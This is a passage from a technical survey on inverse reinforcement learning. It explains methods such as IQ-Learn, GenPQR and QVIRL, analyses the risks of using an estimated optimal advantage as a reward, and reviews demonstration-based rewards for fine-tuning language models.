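The method has no reinforcement learning step. The transition probabilities cancel as they do in AIRL's derivation, so the formula can match the best possible classifier only if π̃ assigns the recorded actions the same probabilities as the expert does. The best π̃ is therefore the expert's policy, whatever π is. When the actions are discrete, the network computes log π̃ as Q − log Σ exp(Q), the soft advantage that gives the method its name.

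Whole trajectories are hard to use when episodes are long or vary in length, so Barde and colleagues also tried shorter windows, down to a single step. The single-step version assumes that the expert and the learner visit each state equally often. Suppose the expert picks one of two actions 80 per cent of the time in a state that a random learner visits a quarter as often as the expert does. The best single-step fit gives that action a probability of about 74 per cent instead of 80. The error disappears once the learner visits states as often as the expert.

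On simple control tasks, all versions of ASAF reached the expert's performance and stayed there, while GAIL, AIRL and a third method, SQIL, sometimes got worse again. This stability matters because an imitation learner never sees the true reward and can't tell when to stop training. On simulated walking robots, the single-step version did well throughout, but the whole-trajectory version struggled. On Pommerman, a game in which the agent has to trap an opponent with bombs, every version beat the three other methods, but so did behavioural cloning. The gain there may come from fitting a policy directly rather than from the classifier.

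ASAF produces a policy, whose logarithm gives an advantage. It doesn't select one of the rewards that fit, and Barde and colleagues leave learning transferable rewards to future work.

### One network for the policy and the reward

*IQ-Learn* (2021) learns a single function Q and derives everything else from it. With V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)), the policy is exp(Q − V) and the reward is

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

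For a fixed policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward and each reward to exactly one Q, so the search can run over Q instead. The usual formulation alternates between finding a reward that favours the expert and finding the best policy for that reward. Here a formula gives the best policy for any Q, which leaves one quantity to maximise:

E_expert[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − c E_expert[r_Q(s,a)²]

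The first term is the expert's average reward. The second subtracts the most that any policy could earn, including the entropy bonus, and the third penalises large rewards with a weight c. The objective is concave in Q and has a single maximum, although training a neural network may not reach it.

The algorithm updates Q by gradient steps on this objective. If the actions are continuous, it can't compute the sum over actions exactly, so it also trains a policy towards exp(Q − V) with SAC's update. It then computes the reward of a recorded transition as Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

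Averaged over the expert's discounted visits, V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)V(s₀), by the same cancellation as in shaping. The first two terms together therefore equal the average of Q − V, which is the average log-probability of the expert's actions. Maximising that alone is behavioural cloning. Kang points out that shifting the state values doesn't change these terms, so only the penalty selects a reward, and the selection is based on a preference among rewards rather than on evidence.

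In the three-state example, rewards that score well on the objective can be far from the true ones. If the demonstrations contain only *invest*, *wait* and *collect*, the objective approaches zero, its highest possible value, when those actions have rewards of 0 and the alternatives have very negative rewards. The true rewards of the three actions are −1, 0 and 10.

Given one demonstration, IQ-Learn reached between 93 and 100 per cent of the expert's return on five simulated robots. On the humanoid, it scored 5227, compared with 5313 for the expert and 645 for the next best method. It may outperform behavioural cloning partly because the online version uses the learner's own steps to estimate the second term.

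The evidence for *IQ-Learn*'s rewards is weaker. On Hopper, they correlate at 0.99 with the true rewards, but one task can't show that the penalty generally leads to the right reward. *IQ-Learn* acknowledges that the rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments. *LS-IQ* (2023) found that the method also suffers from reward bias, a problem Kostrikov and colleagues had studied in adversarial imitation. It changed the formula for r_Q to correct this bias.

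### Settling the open choice with outside knowledge

GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, makes the choice of V explicit. For each state, the user specifies the reward's average, g(s), over a reference distribution of actions, μ(a|s). If μ puts all its weight on one action, that action is the anchor action of the previous section. The method then has three steps.

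1. Fit a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities as log π.
2. Estimate the function Q that satisfies Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Σ μ(a′|s′)Q(s′,a′)]. The standard way is to start from zero, compute the right side for every recorded transition, fit Q to the results by regression, and repeat.
3. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s)Q(s,b) + g(s).

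Step 2 evaluates the fixed policy μ, so it doesn't require a search for an optimal policy. Step 3 gives an advantage relative to μ, shifted by g.

Suppose we know the average reward of the two actions in each state of the three-state example: 0 in S, 1 in M and 5 in G. The reference distribution μ gives each action a probability of one half.

| State | Action | log π | Q | Average Q in the state | Inferred reward |
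|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | invest | −0.002 | −8.103 | −7.103 | −1 |
| S | take | −6.103 | −6.103 | −7.103 | 1 |
| M | wait | −0.001 | −10.001 | −9.001 | 0 |
| M | quit | −7.001 | −8.001 | −9.001 | 2 |
| G | collect | −0.00005 | −5.000 | −10.000 | 10 |
| G | leave | −10.000 | −15.000 | −10.000 | 0 |

The inferred rewards match the true ones. If we had assumed an average of zero in every state, a common default, the inferred rewards would have been ±0.46 in S, ±1.25 in M and ±5 in G. These are exactly the advantages of the random learner from the section on critics. They explain the expert's behaviour equally well, so a user who assumes zero gets a valid advantage but not the true reward.

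The main theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in Q plus a multiple of the error in log π. The multiple grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), and it is larger if the expert rarely takes the actions that μ favours.

The experiments compare GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which requires an anchor action and learns its value only from transitions where the expert took it. Both methods used the same estimated policy on a synthetic problem where the anchor's true reward is zero. With 200 recorded trajectories and a rarely used anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were close, at 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because GenPQR learns from every transition.

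### Keeping the uncertainty

Someone who doesn't know a reference reward can still report a range of answers. QVIRL, a variational method by Bajgar and colleagues, does this with a distribution over Q*. It models the expert's policy as proportional to exp(βQ*), using ordinary rather than soft values, so differences in log π between actions in the same state are β times the differences in Q*.

ValueWalk, an earlier method from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024), also works with Q-values to avoid repeated planning. However, it samples from the posterior, which becomes too slow in large problems. QVIRL instead trains a network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each Q*(s,a), plus a vector that determines how strongly any two Q-values are correlated.

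The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choices unchanged. The data can therefore determine the difference between two Q-values while leaving both uncertain. A method that treated the two as independent could not represent this. To turn Q-values into rewards, QVIRL also needs the distribution of the highest Q-value in the next state, which has no exact formula when there are several actions. QVIRL therefore takes the maximum of two Q-values at a time and approximates each result by a Gaussian.

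Bajgar and colleagues tested the intervals on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true reward in 90 per cent of states.

| Method | States whose true reward falls in the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% |

AVRIL, an earlier variational method, keeps a single estimate of Q, so it greatly underestimates the uncertainty in the reward. The true rewards in this test came from a Gaussian distribution, which suits QVIRL's Gaussian prior. With real demonstrators, nobody knows the right prior, and the prior determines how much weight each choice of V gets, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

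QVIRL also works from raw pixels. It scored 19.7 on the video game Pong, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 740 for IQ-Learn. QVIRL was much better at predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations it hadn't trained on, with an average log-likelihood of −2.1 on Pong, compared with −12.4 for IQ-Learn.

The uncertainty can also guide data collection. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL chose the states from which the expert should demonstrate next, and its policy improved considerably faster than with randomly chosen states.

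### When the expert's randomness means something else

All these readings of the advantage or the reward assume that the expert makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an expert for whom the identity fails because they usually take the best action but sometimes pick one at random. This expert's demonstrations show which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others.

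Suppose an expert in the three-state example takes the wrong action 5 per cent of the time in every state, however much reward the mistake loses. The log-odds are then 2.94 everywhere, so all three mistakes look equally bad, although their true advantages are −6.1, −7 and −10. Even if we knew the true rewards of *take*, *quit* and *leave*, we would infer rewards of −0.55 for *invest*, 2.25 for *wait* and 2.94 for *collect*, instead of −1, 0 and 10. We could not detect the error from the demonstrations, because every policy that gives each action a positive probability can be explained by some reward.

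Even when the assumption holds, log π is as hard to estimate for rare actions as AIRL's score. More skilled experts make it harder to measure how bad a mistake is, because they make mistakes less often. In the three-state example, the soft expert quits in M with probability 0.0009, so 1000 recorded visits contain about one such step. There is a 40 per cent chance that they contain none, in which case the estimated advantage of *quit* is minus infinity. If they contain three, the estimate is −5.8 instead of −7.0. The error bound for GenPQR grows with 1/√p, where p is the lowest probability of any action, and this factor is about 150 for *leave*.

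A common remedy is to raise very small probabilities to a fixed minimum, but this introduces other errors. With a minimum of 0.01, the estimated advantage of *leave* is −4.6 instead of −10. If *leave* is the anchor action, with a known reward of 0, the inferred reward of *collect* falls from 10 to 4.6.

GenPQR can avoid relying on a rare anchor by using the expert's mix of actions as the reference distribution, if a second dataset records average outcomes in each state. In a simulation with 20 actions and 5000 trajectories of such outcome data, the error was 0.21 with this method and 0.44 with the anchor alone.

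## What happens when the advantage itself is used as the reward?

The exact optimal advantage works as a reward because an agent that maximises it behaves optimally. But even a small error in the estimate can make the agent loop forever or end an episode too early. This matters for any method that produces an advantage, such as log π from the expert's choices, because the obvious next step is to train a learner on that advantage.

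*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses the use of the optimal advantage, A*, as a reward. The data are preferences rather than demonstrations. A person sees two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. The analysis of A* as a reward doesn't depend on how A* was estimated, so it also applies to advantages learned from demonstrations.

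### How preferences lead to an advantage

Most methods that learn from preferences assume that people compare *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the *regret model* instead, in which people compare how far each segment departs from optimal behaviour. The regret of a segment is its summed optimal advantage with the sign reversed. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

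P(1 over 2) = σ(Σ₁ A*(s,a) − Σ₂ A*(s,a))

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people choose each segment equally often. But each step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and each step away has an advantage of −2, so the regret model predicts that people choose the segment towards the goal 98 per cent of the time. In the three-state example, the partial return model predicts that people choose *invest*, *quit* over *invest*, *wait* 88 per cent of the time, while the regret model predicts that they choose *invest*, *wait* 99.9 per cent of the time.

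The regret model predicted people's choices in a gridworld better than the partial return model did, and it led to better policies. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret determine a reward with the correct optimal policies, but preferences based on partial return don't always do so.

The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. The 2026 method *SP3O* has a weaker requirement, and its paper points out that estimating the optimal advantage takes an understanding of the environment's transitions. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give an example where that understanding is wrong. A person believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, near a treasure, and so prefers segments that move left. A learner that uses the real layout, and assumes the person knows it too, infers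 a large reward on the left.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people's choices moved towards the regret or partial return model when they were trained in that model, or when the interface showed them the corresponding quantity for each segment. Changing only the wording of the question had a less consistent effect.

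The learning algorithm finds a function g(s,a) whose sums over the segments best predict people's choices between them. Anyone who assumes the partial return model treats g as the reward and trains an agent on it. But if people chose by regret, g estimates A*, so the agent is trained with the advantage as its reward.

### Why the exact advantage works

Knox and colleagues prove that if the maximum of a reward r over actions is 0 in every state, then acting *greedily* on r, meaning always taking an action with the highest immediate reward, is optimal. The proof has three steps.

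1. No reward is positive, so no policy can have a return above 0. Therefore V*(s) ≤ 0.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0. An agent that always takes such an action has a return of 0, so V*(s) = 0.
3. The value of an action is then Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] = r(s,a).

The actions with the highest immediate reward therefore also have the highest long-run value. The optimal advantage meets the theorem's condition by definition, since its maximum in every state is 0, and the actions that reach this maximum are the optimal ones under the original reward. Using A* as the reward therefore keeps the same optimal policies, even when transitions are random. (With deterministic transitions, A* is the shaped reward with Φ = V* from the three-state example.)

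The learner's discount factor makes no difference, because it multiplies the next state's optimal value, which is zero. In the three-state example, an agent with γ = 0.1 that learns from the original reward would take the reward of 1 in S. If it learns from the advantages, which already include the original discount factor of 0.9, it invests, because *invest* has a reward of 0 and *take* has a reward of −6.1.

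The result depends on subtracting the value of the current state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example of what can happen if V* itself is the reward. An agent has to pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. After the goal, it spends a long time in a state with zero reward. The intermediate state has a high value because the goal comes next, so an agent rewarded with V* stays there forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

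They see the same problem in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. With A* as the reward, the agent can't gain reward by staying in a valuable state, because the values of the next state and the current one cancel.

### How an estimate can create a profitable loop

Preferences determine differences between segments but not the overall level of g. If both segments have three steps, adding 0.1 to every g(s,a) raises both sums by 0.3 and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. So the highest estimate in a state can be above or below 0, although the highest true advantage is 0.

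An example problem has two states, X and Y, and no discounting. In X, the agent can *finish*, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or *cross* to Y, for a reward of −0.05. In Y, its only action is to *return* to X, also for a reward of −0.05. The optimal values are V*(X) = 10 and V*(Y) = 9.95.

| Action | True reward | A* | Estimate with an error of +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| finish | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
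| cross | −0.05 | −0.1 | 0 |
| return | −0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| One full loop (cross, return) | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Under A*, each loop loses 0.1, so the agent finishes at once. The estimate instead gives 0.1 for each loop. It also gives 0.1 for finishing, but only once, so an agent that maximises the estimate never finishes. The agent misses the 10 and keeps incurring the penalty for moving. Only heavy discounting prevents this, because looping forever gives a higher return than finishing at once for any γ above about 0.62.

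An error of −0.1 has the opposite effect. Suppose moving between X and Y gives a reward of 0 and *finish* gives −5, so the agent should keep moving. The estimated advantage is then −0.1 for each move and −5.1 for *finish*. With no discounting, the return from moving forever falls without limit, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.99, moving forever returns −10 and finishing returns −5.1, so the agent still finishes. At γ = 0.9, moving forever returns only −1, so the agent correctly keeps moving.

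A constant error can also mislead the agent without a loop if episodes differ in length, as subtracting 10 from every reward did in the three-state example. The error changes behaviour because it accumulates only until the episode ends, so its total depends on the episode's length.

### Ways to avoid the loop

The simplest remedy is to skip reinforcement learning and act greedily on the estimate. In state X, *finish* has an estimate of 0.1 and *cross* has an estimate of 0, so a greedy agent finishes. Adding a constant never changes which action has the highest estimate. Another remedy is to subtract each state's highest estimate from all the estimates in that state, which makes the maximum 0 and satisfies the theorem.

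Both remedies can fail if people judge by partial return, because g is then the actual reward. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying gives a small negative reward and moving gives zero, but moving leads to the bad state, where every action gives a reward of -1. If people judge single steps by their rewards, they prefer moving. A greedy agent would then move, while an agent that uses g as the reward and plans ahead would stay.

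Knox and colleagues therefore look for a remedy that works under either model. They let the agent remain in an *absorbing state* after an episode ends, where every step has a reward of 0, and include some of these steps in the segments that people compare. Suppose one segment has one ordinary step followed by two absorbing steps, while another has three ordinary steps. Adding 0.1 to each ordinary step now raises the first sum by 0.1 and the second by 0.3, so the preferences contain information about the level of g. In adversarial imitation, Kostrikov and colleagues learn the absorbing state's reward instead of setting it to 0.

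### Tests in small gridworlds

All the preferences in these tests were simulated using the regret model, so the tests measure the effect of the mistake when that model is correct. In 90 small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues shifted the advantage estimates so that the maximum in every state was 0. Using the shifted estimates as a reward then gave the same performance as acting greedily on them, as the theorem predicts.

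Next, they tested unshifted estimates in 1,080 runs, which combined the 90 gridworlds with three amounts of data (10, 100 or 1,000 preferences), two segment lengths, and preferences with or without random noise. They used the highest-reward loop under each estimate to predict which method would do better.

| Most profitable loop | The agent should finish | The agent should continue forever |
|---|---|---|
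| Gains reward | acting greedily is at least as good | using the estimate as a reward is at least as good |
| Loses reward | using the estimate as a reward is at least as good | acting greedily is at least as good |

This table follows the paper's explanation that a loop with positive total reward keeps the agent from finishing. The paper's own table lists the methods the other way round, which is probably a misprint, since that version would favour an agent that never finishes tasks it should finish.

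The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the prediction. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. This is good evidence that loops cause the difference, but the prediction came from studying 90 small gridworlds, so it still needs a test on new tasks. The low number of differences may not hold for larger tasks, because each grid had at most ten squares and larger tasks offer many more possible loops.

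Another test used 30 gridworlds and segments of three steps. Without absorbing states, agents that used the estimate as a reward performed poorly. Including absorbing states moved the highest estimate in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved these agents, but had little effect on greedy ones. (A caption in the paper reports the improvement for the greedy agents instead, but the main text and an appendix contradict it.) The highest estimates still weren't exactly 0, so some bias towards finishing or continuing remained.

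The advantage also made learning faster. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, which learns action values by trial and error, in 100 gridworlds. The algorithm learned fastest with the exact A* as the reward, next fastest with an estimate of A* based on 100,000 preferences, and slowest with the true reward. One reason is that Q-learning started with every value at 0, which already matched the optimal state values under A*. With the true reward, it had to learn the state values as well. The comparison may also favour the advantage because they tuned Q-learning's settings on ten learned advantage functions.

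In the published version, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) add that acting greedily on the learned advantage outperformed every variant that used reinforcement learning. Faster learning is therefore a weak reason to use an advantage as a reward, because anyone who trusts the advantage can choose actions from it directly. Knox, Stone and colleagues (2024) also say in their conference slides that A* should not be used as a reward.

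### Judging steps or rewarding them

VLB-IRL uses the advantage to score steps while it fits a separate reward, which the learner maximises. This makes errors in the advantage less dangerous. An error of +0.1 raises the sigmoid score of an optimal action from 0.50 to 0.52, and the scores aren't summed across steps. When the advantage is the reward, the learner maximises a sum that includes these errors, so it favours behaviour whose advantage is overestimated.

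The effect of an error also depends on its source. If an advantage is computed from a fixed reward with the formula r + γV(s′) − V(s), errors in V act as shaping and cancel around a loop, provided V is 0 once the episode has ended. Errors from a network that outputs the advantage directly can have any form, so they need not cancel.

A separate reward can still let an agent gain by repeating a loop. With fixed critic values, the exact VLB-IRL reward is logit C plus shaping. Errors in the critic therefore cancel, but the classifier's errors remain in the reward. If the classifier outputs 0.525 instead of 0.5 at every step of a loop, logit C is 0.1 at each step, the same error as in the two-state problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can be positive or negative, to avoid a built-in bias towards surviving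 or ending the episode. Logit C can have either sign, but it can still be too high or too low overall.

Advantages inferred from demonstrations can also fail as rewards. The soft advantage log π works if the learner also gets the entropy bonus, but its highest value in a state is usually below 0, so without the bonus the learner may do better by ending the episode early. Suppose that in each of five states an expert leaves early 5 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between two equally good ways to continue. Without the bonus or discounting, each step forward has a reward of log 0.475 = −0.74, and five steps total −3.7. Leaving at once has a reward of log 0.05 = −3.0, so the learner leaves, although the expert rarely does. Even an exact advantage can fail as a reward if the environment's transitions change, as AIRL's transfer tests showed.

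Knox and colleagues argue that chatbot developers may already be using the advantage in the safer, greedy way. In the method behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, people compare single responses, and training favours responses with a high learned score while ignoring later turns of the conversation. If the score is a reward, this method sets the discount factor γ to 0 without explanation. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring response is correct for any γ.

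The algorithm is the same under both interpretations, so its success doesn't show which one is right. The 2022 paper's human evidence for the regret model comes from a gridworld, not from conversations. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts the regret interpretation and uses negative regret as the score when training a language model on preferences.

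## Do advantage-like rewards learned from demonstrations help language models?

Advantage-like rewards learned from demonstrations have helped language models in most experiments so far, usually by a few percentage points, but results are mixed on whether rewarding each word works better than giving one reward for the whole answer.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. We can treat this as a decision problem in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because each action just adds its token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and most work uses no discounting (γ = 1).

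Language models avoid two difficulties from earlier sections, because the one-step advantage isn't affected by chance and π(a|s) can be read directly from the model instead of being estimated from counts. But another difficulty gets worse. Two texts can follow the same state only if they differ only in their last token, so very few states are linked. AIRL's decomposability condition therefore fails, and AIRL's proof doesn't guarantee that the reward can be separated from shaping.

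### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of each token in the expert's answers. This is behavioural cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is also a special case of IQ-Learn, which derives both a policy and a reward from one function Q. As shown earlier, IQ-Learn's objective without the penalty on large rewards is just the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is exactly what SFT maximises. Since log π = Q − V and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), each token also satisfies

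log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log-probability of a token is therefore its reward plus a difference of values, which makes it a soft advantage.

The proof that IQ-Learn is equivalent to SFT is correct, but the equivalence holds only without the penalty, the one part of IQ-Learn that selects a reward. Li and colleagues also prove that a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward. That theorem requires a penalty, so its guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

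### A reward for every token

The simplest way to use this result would be to train the model further with log π_SFT as the reward. But without an entropy bonus, this reward favors ending the episode early, which here means writing short answers. With the bonus, the best policy would be the fine-tuned model itself, so further training would gain nothing.

Li and colleagues instead subtract the log-probability under π_ref, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

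r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

If the second half of fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, its reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a drop from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.69. Training on r̂ therefore pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it. This may be why the resulting model can surpass the fine-tuned one, and it means that an improvement doesn't prove r̂ is the expert's reward.

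The training uses REINFORCE, with no critic:

1. Start from the fine-tuned model and let it answer a prompt from the demonstrations.
2. Compute r̂ for every token, using fixed copies of the two models.
3. For each token, add up the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.
4. Change the token's log-probability in proportion to this sum.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with rewards of 2, −1 and 1. Adding each token's reward to those that follow it gives 2, 0 and 1. If the model got the whole reward at the end, all three tokens would be credited with 2. A token can't influence the rewards that came before it, so including them in its credit only adds noise.

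Li and colleagues used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model, counting ties as half a win, so 50 per cent means no improvement. LLaMA-3.1-8B had a win rate of 60.6 per cent on AlpacaEval and 62.5 per cent on Arena-Hard, two tests of instruction following. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates for all four models and for three variants of the method.

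| Model | Reward per token | Whole reward at the end | Estimated values added back | Without π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 65.6 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

Rewarding each token did better than rewarding the whole answer in all twelve combinations of model and win-rate test. The margin was 11 to 14 points for Mistral and 0.6 to 5.8 points for the other models. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smallest margins may be due to chance. Without π_ref, every model did worse than or about the same as the fine-tuned one, as expected from the bias towards short answers.

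The rewards can also help locate a mistake. When Li and colleagues changed a multiplication by 1.2 to one by 2.2 in a problem about wages, the wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed. This is a single example, though, and their theoretical guarantee is weak. It ensures only that the real gain is at least the gain in learned reward minus twice the number of tokens times the largest error in any token's reward. For an answer of 200 tokens and an error of 0.1, a gain of 40 in the learned reward might be no real gain.

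### Adding the estimated values back

The column with estimated values is the closest available substitute for the comparison missing from Gui and Doshi's experiments. Rearranging the identity for log π_SFT gives the raw reward:

r(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

VLB-IRL's exact solution has the same form, with logit C in place of log π_SFT. Li and colleagues estimated V from the fine-tuned model and trained on the raw reward. The win rate fell by about 2 to 9 points in all twelve comparisons. On AlpacaEval, it fell from 60.6 to 58.8 for LLaMA and from 61.0 to 53.9 for Mistral.

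In theory, the raw and shaped rewards should produce the same average update. If the raw rewards from some token onward add up to G, the shaped rewards add up to G − V(s). The value V(s) doesn't depend on which token the model chooses, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, but it can reduce the noise. Suppose V(s) is 20, and two equally likely tokens lead to raw sums of 21 and 19. With the raw reward, every sample strongly raises the probability of whichever token the model chose, and the better token becomes the more likely one only after many samples. With the shaped reward, the sums are +1 and −1, so each sample shifts probability toward the better token.

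This is only limited evidence about critics in robot control, because the V in this experiment is not a trained critic. Li and colleagues compute it as the log of the summed exponentials of the network's output scores. Adding 5 to every score in a state raises V by 5 but changes no probability, so fine-tuning doesn't correct this kind of error in V. A critic in PPO, SAC or TD3 at least learns from observed rewards. Those algorithms also estimate state values while they train the policy, so they could remove much of what the raw reward adds, whereas REINFORCE in this experiment has no way to remove it.

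The printed formula for the raw reward also leaves out π_ref. If the experiment had left it out, the raw reward should have produced the same bias towards short answers as the last column of the table. The raw reward scored 8 to 13 points higher than that column, so the experiment probably kept π_ref.

The experiment shows that adding poorly estimated values to a reward can do harm even when shaping theory predicts no change. An accurate value function might still help. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) tries to improve accuracy by giving the value function several other attempts at the same problem, and their rewards, before it scores the tokens of a new attempt.

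### When one reward per answer works better

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got nearly the opposite result with R-AIRL, an adversarial method for multi-step reasoning problems. The classifier's positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same answer. Its negative examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted. If it only had to separate the expert's solutions from the model's, it could do so by recognising the writing style. The reward is the logit of the classifier's output.

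Fanconi and colleagues trained the classifier on the last token only, every fifteenth token, or every token. The table shows the percentage of test questions that the trained model answered correctly with the last-token and every-token versions, in that order.

| Model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU-Pro (mainly science) | MedReason (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 / 38.4 | 48.5 / 43.8 | 67.1 / 66.5 |
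| Llama3.1-8B | 80.6 / 64.6 | 43.3 / 37.9 | 77.6 / 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 / 89.6 | 55.6 / 55.1 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

The version with one reward per answer did best of the three in 7 of 9 settings and beat the per-token version in 8. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 2 points, so only four of the differences are clear. With the best version for each setting, R-AIRL also beat supervised fine-tuning in 7 of 9 settings. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 70.1 on GSM8K, well below 85.8 but far above 38.4.

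They attribute this to noise in the reward, because a classifier that judges every token makes more mistakes. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a classifier trained on demonstrations with automatic answer checks, also reports that adversarial training was unstable and that engineering work reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

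The labels may also contribute. A wrong solution can be correct until its last line, but every token in it counts as negative. At best, the classifier can estimate how often solutions with the same beginning end up among the positive examples. That estimate behaves like a state value, not an advantage, and R-AIRL also leaves out the log π term that turns AIRL's score into an advantage. So a token can get a high reward just because the solution was already going well.

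The change in this reward from one token to the next is more informative. Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward between tokens. With the per-token classifier, the drop was within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of solutions, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Their best result, 86.1 per cent, allowed a margin of seven tokens, for which chance is about 56 per cent. The classifier had been trained on solutions with inserted errors, so this test favours it. Still, a per-token reward can evidently help to find mistakes even when it is a poor reward for training.

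R-AIRL and the method of Li and colleagues also use per-token rewards differently. R-AIRL averages the rewards over a whole solution, compares that average with the averages for other solutions to the same problem, and gives every token the resulting credit. If a solution's three tokens had rewards of 2, −1 and 1, their average would be 0.67, and all three would receive the same credit after the comparison. The experiment therefore varies how R-AIRL scores a whole solution, whereas Li and colleagues varied how to divide the credit among its tokens.

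Other differences could explain the results. Li and colleagues take their reward from two fixed models, while R-AIRL keeps retraining its classifier as the model changes. The tasks also differ. GPT-4o's preferences may depend on style, but an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time.

### Later methods based on demonstrations

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, learn a reward for every token and start from the same optimality variable as Gui and Doshi, with p(O = 1|s,a) proportional to exp(r). They condition the likelihood of a demonstration on every step being optimal, which is the repair to VLB-IRL suggested earlier. Training raises the reward of the expert's solutions and lowers that of the model's, giving each of the model's solutions a weight of

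exp(total reward) / π(solution)

The weight corrects for the fact that the model is not yet optimal for the current reward.

Besides demonstrations, their method uses the model's correct solutions as expert data. It also adds the learned reward, with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, to a reward for correct final answers. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and two programming tests.

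| Model | Task | Answer checks only | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | mathematics | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | programming | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | programming | 35.5 | 39.8 |

The smallest gain, 1.8 points, is fragile because about 1.3 points of it come from the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems. A difference of two problems therefore accounts for most of the gain. (The paper's text gives the gain as 2.8 points, but the averages in its table differ by 1.8.) Qwen2.5-3B improved by 13.6 points on another test, Math-500, when trained with only the learned reward, which is stronger evidence that this reward is useful.

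Rewards for whole answers have also continued to work. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, train a small classifier on eight features describing an answer's helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. After supervised fine-tuning, the model won 79.0 per cent of comparisons with the original. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8 per cent, while training on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores themselves lowered it to 73.8. The demonstrations therefore supplied information about how to combine the features. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) also judges whole answers, using a critic that learns to tell the model's answer from the expert's.

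### Progress under another policy

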